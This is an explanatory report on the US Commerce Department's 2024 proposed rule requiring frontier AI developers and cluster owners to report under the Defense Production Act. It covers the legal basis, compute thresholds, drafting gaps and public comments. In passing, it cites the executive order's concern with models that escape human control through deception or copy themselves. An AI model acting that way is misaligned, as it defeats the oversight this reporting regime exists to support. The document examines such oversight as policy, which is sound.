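# The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for frontier AI models under Executive Order 14110

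## The executive order, the Defense Production Act and the first survey of AI developers

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The rule depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS never issued a final version of the rule. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to part 702 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which still ends at section 702.6.

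One part of the plan did take effect in January 2024, when BIS sent AI developers a mandatory survey. The agency used a power to question private industry that Congress created in the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

All the documents use a few technical terms. Developers train a modern AI model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be capable of. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws and dangerous capabilities.

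The White House was worried about "dual-use foundation models". BIS repeated the order's definition of the term in its proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

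A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, he wrote, but someone with the finished model can often strip out its safeguards for a few hundred.

### Section 4.2 of the order

In section 4.2(a) of the order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports.

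Section 4.2(a)(i) covered companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one. They had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about their current and planned training, including its physical and digital security. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, with a description of anything they had done in response to those results.

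The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report, but did not require them to run these tests or to wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

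Section 4.2(a)(ii) applied more widely, to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. But it required them to report only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, not what they used it for.

Someone then had to decide which models and clusters were large enough. Section 4.2(b) left that to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and set interim thresholds:

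- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data center with internal network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. It would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so both would take longer in practice. Biden's advisers evidently thought a much smaller model could be dangerous if it had been trained on genetic data.

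The executive order's interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" above the limit, but section 4.2(a)(i) also covers companies that only plan to train one. BIS adopted the broader reading and also surveyed companies with such plans.

### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

The order invoked the DPA, which is better known for letting presidents put defense orders ahead of a factory's other orders. The relevant part is section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), which allows the president to obtain information from any person, demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence to clarify that this includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS's surveys are based on that sentence.

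Congress requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before starting it, and to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

The survey power in section 705 of the DPA belongs to the president. President Barack Obama delegated it in the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012). Section 104(d) of that order assigns the Secretary of Commerce to analyze the industrial base. Section 802 delegates the president's powers under title VII of the DPA, which includes section 705, to the heads of agencies and lets them delegate further. The Secretary then re-delegated the survey power to BIS.

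Section 802 of Obama's order ties subpoenas to powers in other parts of the order but does not list the clause on industry analyses. The list begins with "shall include", so it may not be complete, and BIS assumes in its own regulations that it can subpoena a company that ignores a survey.

Those regulations are part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS issued them in the Federal Register (2015), although it says that it and its predecessors had run compulsory surveys since the mid-1980s. Anyone who receives a survey must return a complete answer by the deadline, even if they have a non-disclosure agreement with a customer. BIS may extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks. It may also, at its discretion, exempt some recipients, including any firm that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter in an industry full of start-ups.

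If a company refuses to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the court is in contempt. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine, which Congress last raised in 1992, is trivial next to the cost of training a large model, so the prospect of prison or a contempt ruling puts more pressure on companies to comply.

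Section 705 also bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that it deems confidential, or that the company asks it to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to answer. Under part 702, BIS treats every survey response as confidential from the start, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS holds the president's power to allow disclosure.

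An ordinary industrial base survey begins when another agency, often the Defense Department or NASA, asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to look at an industry. BIS then sends companies a long questionnaire about employment, suppliers, finances, research spending and competition, usually to find where American manufacturing capacity is shrinking. The US Space Industry Deep Dive, for example, also asked about patents, research programs and training opportunities, and BIS released the data only in aggregate. On its page for another survey, BIS told companies that it would treat any forecasts as speculative and use them only for statistics.

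The AI survey used the same legal power to collect a different sort of information. Section 4.2 called for details of individual models, including their dangerous capabilities and the measures protecting their weights, and companies' plans were among the government's main interests. In its 2024 proposal, BIS linked the survey to defense by arguing that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already relied on AI, so the government had to know which models were available, reliable and secure. Lawmakers and industry groups later disputed whether the DPA authorized such requirements.

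### The survey of January 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the public face of the effort, used the DPA to compel AI developers to respond from the start. In 2021 her department had given companies 45 days to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about the semiconductor shortage, though she told Fortune (2021) that she had warned industry representatives she might invoke the DPA if they didn't respond.

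Alan Estevez, who had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, headed BIS under Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Thea Rozman Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, ran the bureau's regulatory and licensing work and later signed the proposed rule. At the White House, Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed convened the AI Council, a group of senior officials from the agencies carrying out Biden's order.

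BIS issued the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That day, Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that her department was using the DPA for a survey requiring companies to tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data.

That description was too broad. The order's threshold for a general model was 10^26 operations, and as late as September 2024 BIS wrote that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A company could have trained a new language model every week and stayed far below it. The threshold also applied to any type of model, not just language models. The law firm Akin Gump summarized the speech more carefully in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), referring to models trained with a significant amount of computing power. "Every time" was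 also wrong, at least for the moment, since BIS had described its surveys in 2015 as "one-time exercises".

Raimondo announced a second plan at the same event, adding to the potential for confusion. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), she said Commerce was starting to require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train a large language model. This plan came from sections 4.2(c) to (e) of the order and had a separate legal basis in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dates from 2015. The cloud company would have reported the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and verify who their customers were. US developers training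 their own models, the targets of the DPA survey, had nothing to report under this plan.

Three days later the White House announced that agencies had finished all of the order's 90-day tasks. Its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), listed the use of the DPA "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information" and, separately, the draft cloud rule. BIS had sent out a questionnaire the previous Friday, but the wording about the DPA makes it sound as if a reporting system was already operating. When BIS published its proposal in September, lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote in a note reproduced by Mondaq that the January statement now appeared to refer to the survey.

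The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS did not name them in its proposal or say how many there were. When Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) gave OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies the order would affect. Judging from the order's text, these three probably received the survey.

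Some of the survey's questions can be guessed from an industry complaint. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, also criticized the existing survey in its October 2024 comment on the proposed rule (SIIA, 2024). It wanted BIS to ask whether a company had the right safety measures in place "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment, so the survey presumably asked when a company would pause. The association also objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to judge whether a model is fit for release, which suggests the survey asked whether they had made that judgment. It thought that the set of benchmarks (standard tests of general performance) BIS collected and the questions on evaluations for dangerous capabilities would both need regular revision.

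The letter does not quote the questions, and the people who wrote it had an interest in making them look clumsy. Still, the objections are very specific for a questionnaire that nobody had seen. If they are accurate, BIS was asking how companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which goes well beyond counting suppliers and employees.

Even less is public about the answers. At least some companies responded, since the proposal refers to "companies that completed the survey", but BIS reported no findings, and section 705 would have kept it from publishing individual responses. Its one relevant estimate was that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in September 2024, a surprisingly wide range for an agency that had just sent the industry a compulsory survey. To support its statement that virtually all existing models fell below the threshold, BIS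 cited a public list compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Perhaps it kept the numbers vague to protect the respondents, or perhaps it had learned little from the survey about which companies exceeded the thresholds.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Estevez presented the rule as a continuation of BIS's "long history" of defense industry surveys, but said little about the survey itself. Kendler described it in the same release as a system to identify new capabilities at the frontier of AI research. These are rather different purposes, and only Estevez's resembles what BIS had used the power for before. Raimondo also tied AI reporting to defense in June 2024, when Representative Jay Obernolte asked her at a budget hearing what it had to do with defense supply chains.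 "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," she replied, before listing AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as the modern equivalent. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) records the exchange, in a hostile account by an advocacy group that opposed the reporting requirement.

Estevez was more forthcoming about the state of BIS when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in the last days of the Biden administration. The transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, is dated January 14, 2024, but the event took place a year later. Estevez said he spent a lot of time talking to people at AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to set export controls on chips. Developers were supposed to tell BIS how they guarded their model weights, but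 he said its budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for one new office, and its computers were so old that staff had to search some licensing records by hand.

BIS called the 2024 survey a "pilot" in its September press release. Biden's order had asked for ongoing reports. Instead of sending out a new survey whenever it wanted newer answers, BIS proposed adding a standing reporting requirement to part 702.

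## What the September 2024 proposal would have required

BIS proposed the standing reporting requirement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) and gave the public 30 days, until October 11, to comment. The new section 702.7 takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, and a longer preamble explains what BIS meant the section to do. The preamble and the section don't always match, and only the section would have become law.

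### Who would have had to report

The proposal would have required "covered U.S. persons" to report. BIS defined these as US citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and any individual located in the United States. The proposal did not exempt universities, nonprofits or small firms, so only the computing thresholds would have limited how many had to report.

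The definition covers an American engineer at a laboratory in Paris and a French engineer visiting San Francisco. It doesn't cover a foreign company that trains a model in a Texas data center without setting up a US entity, because BIS applied the location test only to individuals. BIS did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which, unlike foreign branches, are legally separate from their parent companies. BIS presumably didn't want individual engineers to file their own notifications, but it never explained who "conducts" a training run when employees carry it out for a company.

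### The two triggers

A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. The first of the two applicable activities was training any AI model using more than 10^26 operations. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS left out the order's lower threshold for biological models and planned a separate survey for them.

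BIS tripled the network speed in the order's interim cluster test to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, which would have covered more clusters, since a company could no longer stay under the limit by dividing its machines between two buildings with a fast connection. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so if A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. BIS did not specify whether the 300 gigabits applied to each cable or to each machine, so a server with several network cards could pass the test on one reading and fail it on the other.

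To apply the training trigger, a developer has to count operations. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives the usual approximation: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some engineers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which would halve the total, but BIS included a note requiring developers to count it as two.

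Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed it. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those active parameters, so a model can be very large and still stay well below the threshold.

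A developer can also work from the hardware, by multiplying a cluster's theoretical speed by the length of the run and by utilization, the share of that speed the machines actually achieve. With 40% utilization, a cluster at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 30% utilization, it would take about 39 days. Utilization significantly affects these estimates. In *Thomson*, the figure for the larger model was 2.2 times higher with measured utilization than with a flat assumption of 30%.

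The number of chips that makes a cluster reportable depends on how their speed is measured. Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the proposal, and its speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's datasheet for the SXM version gives speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised figure. BIS excluded sparsity, so the table halves Nvidia's numbers.

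| Number format | Operations per second, one H100 | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (stored in 32 bits) | 4.95 × 10^14 | about 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |

BIS did not specify which number format to use. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the fastest one, and developers can use 8-bit numbers for at least part of a training run, but 16-bit was the more common choice. A company with 100,000 H100s would have been about 1% under the threshold if its capacity were measured at 16-bit, and at nearly twice the threshold if it were measured at 8-bit.

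Either way, this was a very large cluster when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power equaled about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, barely enough for one reportable cluster at 16 bits. By the end of 2025, it equaled 1.7 million H100s.

### The reporting calendar

Notifications would have been due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would have covered plans for the next six months, so the April notification would have listed everything planned until October 15. Because the dates were only three months apart, a training run planned well in advance would normally have appeared in two notifications, letting BIS see whether the plan had changed. Companies that had fully answered the 2024 survey would have had to report only what was new.

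The notification would only have had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found something missing, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit, and another 14 each time its resubmission was incomplete. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, the only deadline for which section 702.7 included an option to extend.

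BIS set no deadline for itself. If a company filed on April 15 and BIS sent questions on May 1, the answers would be due on May 31. If BIS found them incomplete on June 10, the company would have until June 24 to fix them. If BIS then asked for clarification on July 1, the response would be due on July 8, a week before the next notification. A busy developer might never have been finished with the process. If BIS was slow, a month-long training run could end before BIS asked about it.

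In each of the seven quarters after notifying BIS, a company would have had to either report new activities or affirm that there were none. After a single notification on April 15, 2025, the last affirmation would have been due on January 15, 2027.

Section 702.7 limits the quarterly affirmations to people and companies that have already filed a notification. BIS described this duty more loosely in the preamble, where it wrote that covered persons with nothing to report "would only be required to affirm that fact to BIS each quarter". Read literally, that would have required hundreds of millions of emails a quarter, because every American citizen is a covered person.

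### The questions and the workload

The proposal would have required BIS to ask about four topics and allowed it to add others. Three came from section 4.2(a)(i) of Biden's order: training and its security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth, by far the widest, covered anything else about how safe and reliable a dual-use foundation model was, and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS also attributed the fourth topic to section 4.2(a)(i), but that section does not list it.

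BIS justified the questions by saying that the defense industry needed available, reliable and secure models. It wanted to know how many companies were developing them so that the government could decide whether to stimulate development. This purpose was quite different from the fear of dangerous models that had prompted the order. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

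Section 702.7 provided for no source of information other than the company's own answers. BIS included no procedure for checking a compute figure, although section 705 of the DPA would have let it inspect a company's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same reliance on self-reported figures in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

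BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and that there would be between zero and 15 of them. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter, roughly two weeks of one person's time. A single company would need the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. The low end of the range is inconsistent with the hours estimate, since zero companies would do no work. Two weeks a quarter seems low for a company that has to collect red-team results and security details from several teams and have lawyers check them, but it would be a small burden for a firm that can afford such a training run.

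BIS planned to collect the answers under its existing paperwork clearance for industrial base surveys, and considered the extra hours too few to change the clearance's overall estimate. It also certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses, because all the companies above the thresholds were "well-resourced technology companies". That was a safe assumption in 2024, but the standard BIS used defines a small business partly by annual revenue, with a maximum of $47 million. An AI start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could fall below that limit.

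### How many models have passed the threshold

BIS said that virtually all existing models fell below the training threshold. It relied on an Epoch AI study that listed 81 models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

The statement was out of date by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10^26, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 but estimated that only two of them exceeded 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It labeled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It gave no figure for eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at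 about 5 × 10^26.

Public estimates put at least two models above the threshold, and probably three. The real number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2027 was 10 to 80, depending on investment and on how many companies kept up with the leaders. These projections count notable models rather than companies, so fewer companies would have notified BIS. BIS also expected to raise the threshold over time.

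Outsiders have to estimate training compute because many developers don't publish it. Even the records labeled "confident" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the speculative ones by a factor of 30. GPT-4.5 is on the mid-2025 list at 6.4 × 10^25, so it would be over the reporting threshold if that estimate were too low by a factor of two. Developers have much better numbers. Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that AI companies already track their computing power and should have to publish it. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have received the figures but kept them confidential.

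### Gaps in the drafting

The training trigger applies to any AI model, but the listed questions are mostly about dual-use foundation models. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a video generator would have had to notify BIS, but it could have answered most of the questions by saying that its model posed no serious risk to security and so did not meet the definition. BIS provided no procedure for settling disagreements over whether a model met the definition, and nobody can be sure before training is finished what a model will be able to do. The second half of the fourth topic, on risks to national security, isn't limited to dual-use models, so BIS could probably have used it to get the information.

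Biden's order required cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, but the proposal's four listed topics included neither. BIS could have added both because the list was open-ended. However, BIS "must" cover the listed topics, so on a strict reading it would have had to ask a company that only rents out computers about the red-team results of models the company had never trained.

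A larger problem is that BIS did not explain whether successive stages of training count as one run. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning, the further training that developers do after the main run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its answers, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be reportable, but neither stage would be reportable alone.

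Adding up all training compute also causes problems. If the original training counts toward the total, a small firm that briefly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26-operation model has a reportable model. If it doesn't count, a developer can stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. *Thomson* adds up all training stages when checking its models against the European threshold, and Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model. BIS could have adopted either practice in one sentence, with an exception for firms that make small changes to other developers' models.

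The proposal was unclear about whether companies had to report a training run that they planned and completed between two quarterly reporting dates. If a company decided on April 20 to train a model above the threshold and finished on July 10, it would have had no plan to report on April 15, and the run would have been over by July 15. BIS wrote in the preamble that it wanted companies to report "activities that occurred during that quarter" as well as plans for the next six months. Section 702.7 would have required a notification from anyone who "engages in" an applicable activity, which seems to cover the July 10 run, but it required the notification to identify only activities planned for the following six months. A company's lawyers could have argued that the notification did not have to include the completed run.

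This might not have mattered much in 2024, because few companies could organize such a run in under three months, but it would matter more now. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site trained one model using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, it would pass 10^26 operations in a little over four days.

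Biden's order required reporting from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. BIS repeated those words in the preamble, but in section 702.7 it referred to "coming into possession" of a cluster rather than possessing one. A company that already owned its cluster when the rule took effect, and did not expand it or train a large enough model on it, could have argued that it had nothing to report.

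## How lawmakers, industry and safety groups responded

Critics in Congress attacked the reporting requirement in the spring of 2024, before BIS had proposed its rule, questioning whether the agency had any right to demand the information. The trade associations that commented in October did not raise that question but complained about the workload. AI safety groups supported the proposal and mostly wanted BIS to collect more information.

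No comment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta is known, so the evidence of industry opinion comes mainly from trade associations. They are an imperfect guide, since most of SIIA's members, for example, would have had nothing to report. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, filed its own comment.

### Whether the DPA allowed it

BIS argued in the Federal Register that the defense industry needed available, reliable and secure models, and that the government needed warning of how adversaries might use them. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to help military equipment cope with unfamiliar environments and unexpected signals. Other countries were working on similar military uses, so American contractors would need these models to keep up. An unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one.

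This argument is weakest in explaining which companies BIS chose. BIS's examples of AI in defense included software that flies drones or removes noise from radar signals, and almost no model in use had reached the reporting threshold. If BIS had mainly wanted to know whether contractors could get reliable AI, it would probably have surveyed the contractors. BIS could answer that it expected the largest models to matter most in future, which was reasonable, but it took the threshold from an order about dangerous models.

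Critics made much the same point before BIS published its reasons. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records a March 21, 2024 hearing of its subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, asked of the reporting requirement, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She cited a letter to Raimondo in which 20 state attorneys general had argued that the DPA lets the government promote production but not act as gatekeeper to a new technology.

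Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the fullest version of the objection. He said the DPA exists to protect the supply of things the country needs for defense, and nothing threatened the supply of AI, in which the United States led the world. He argued that Section 4.2 would produce more sensitive documents but would not otherwise increase production. He also said that, with 28 AI bills before Congress, the president should not have used the DPA to act first.

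Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, replied that Congress had enacted only 31 laws that session, about half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to act when Congress wouldn't. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, also said the administration had turned to the DPA because Congress had not legislated. This is a poor legal argument, though perhaps a good excuse, because a president doesn't gain a power when Congress fails to use its own.

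A better reply is that section 705 covers information gathering, and the government needs information to find out whether there is a shortage. The critics seemed not to know how often BIS had used the section, though its compulsory surveys were by then decades old. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether anyone had used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said he wasn't aware of it, and Chilson knew only of the new request to AI companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, but the order only required them to report the tests they had done.

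Chilson later said that nobody had used the DPA to make a technology safer or more limited, a version of the objection that still holds after these corrections. William Timmons, another South Carolina Republican, asked whether a chief executive or board member would go to jail if a company refused to comply, and nobody on the panel could answer.

The two most detailed legal analyses disagree. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) before BIS published the proposal, describes as "legally dubious" the arguments that the DPA is about production and that AI is not a national emergency. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defense. But LawAI also found the use of section 705 unusual, because earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order called for reports indefinitely.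 In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, but it suggests how much practice had changed.

Ashley Mehra (2025) takes the opposing view in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepts that section 705 is broad, but points out that the president may collect only the information he needs to administer the DPA, and she reads the act as dealing with tangible needs such as weapons, energy and disaster supplies. She also thinks a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that doesn't clearly grant it.

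The economic half of that last argument looks weak. Mehra had no cost figures, and at $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours comes to $1 million a year for the whole industry. Even if BIS was wrong by a factor of ten, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of the models. She also took many of the order's aims, such as preventing bias and labeling AI-generated content, from its opening statements of purpose and principles rather than from section 4.2. She seems to object more to Biden's reasons for using the DPA than to the power itself, since she would have let President Trump use it to make developers disclose security vulnerabilities, or evaluate and train their models to counter foreign attacks. BIS never proposed to require testing or training.

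Others objected more to the precedent than to the law. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that title VII of the DPA, which contains section 705, was meant to play only a marginal role and was the wrong basis for governing frontier AI. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union asked Congress to consider reforms before renewing the act.

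The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question. The group also suggested that BIS mention critical infrastructure. BIS had quoted only the first sentence of the DPA's definition of national defense, and the second sentence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Reporting on a model that could automate attacks on power grids is much easier to justify on that ground than as part of a study of weapons suppliers.

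### How often to report

The three trade associations objected mainly to reporting every quarter. None of them contested BIS's authority in their comments, and SIIA called BIS's expertise in export controls an important factor in giving it the job.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked for the same, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. All three groups divided BIS's estimated 5,000 hours by 15 companies and said the result, about 333 hours each, was too low. The Chamber explained that a company would need to involve the people who run its computers, build and test its models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice.

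None of them offered its own figure. The Chamber also wrongly described 333 hours as the maximum per company. That figure assumes 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, so it is the minimum. The Center for AI Policy responded that the cost of complying is minimal compared with that of developing a large model or running a cluster.

The Chamber asked whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported. CCIA proposed that they should only have to affirm that the cluster was still running, which would have saved them a good deal of work without withholding any new information from BIS.

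BIS wanted to know about plans for the next six months, so under the Chamber's annual schedule it might not have heard about training planned for the other half of the year until that training was over, if at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, thought quarterly reports were about right and anything less frequent than every six months was not enough. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, so the two sides were close on how often companies should report.

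They differed more over what should happen between reports. MIRI wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to do a training run above the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could start a risky run just after filing a report and not disclose it for three months. MIRI also suggested tying the reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run, so that reports would become more frequent if training got faster.

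Hamza Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, asked that companies be required to disclose unforeseen behavior within one week, meaning dangerous capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from their planned activities. This requirement addresses the danger more directly than a compute figure does, but it would be harder to enforce, because a company's staff could argue for weeks about whether a capability was unforeseen, while the company knows when it has decided to train a model.

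Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed allowing BIS to ask questions outside the quarterly schedule in the two weeks before or after a large training run and the two weeks before a release. The youth advocacy group cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after it was public. On a quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

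### Keeping the answers secret

At the March hearing, Mace quoted John Villasenor, also of Brookings, who had warned that the reports would give foreign spies and hackers a "target list" of American AI computing. She noted that hackers had got into Raimondo's email account the year before, then asked the witnesses whether they trusted Commerce with the data. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes.

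Email was an odd choice in the circumstances for BIS to have companies file their reports. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email does little good if someone has broken into the inbox, and suggested a portal like the one CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses for software suppliers. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed keeping email but encrypting it end to end with a public key supplied by BIS (*Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2024).

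BIS had specified email only for the notifications and the affirmations of no activity. It could still choose a safer method for the detailed answers, so it could have met this objection with little rewriting. Villasenor's worry is harder to dismiss, because a central file on how every leading developer guards its weights would be valuable to a spy however the answers were submitted. Cluster locations are less secret, since a very large data center is hard to hide.

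All three associations also raised the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Chamber and CCIA asked BIS to exempt the reports, and SIIA asked whether it would. The reports were probably already exempt, because the act exempts information that another statute protects and section 705 protects survey answers. One sentence in the final rule would have given companies the written confirmation they wanted.

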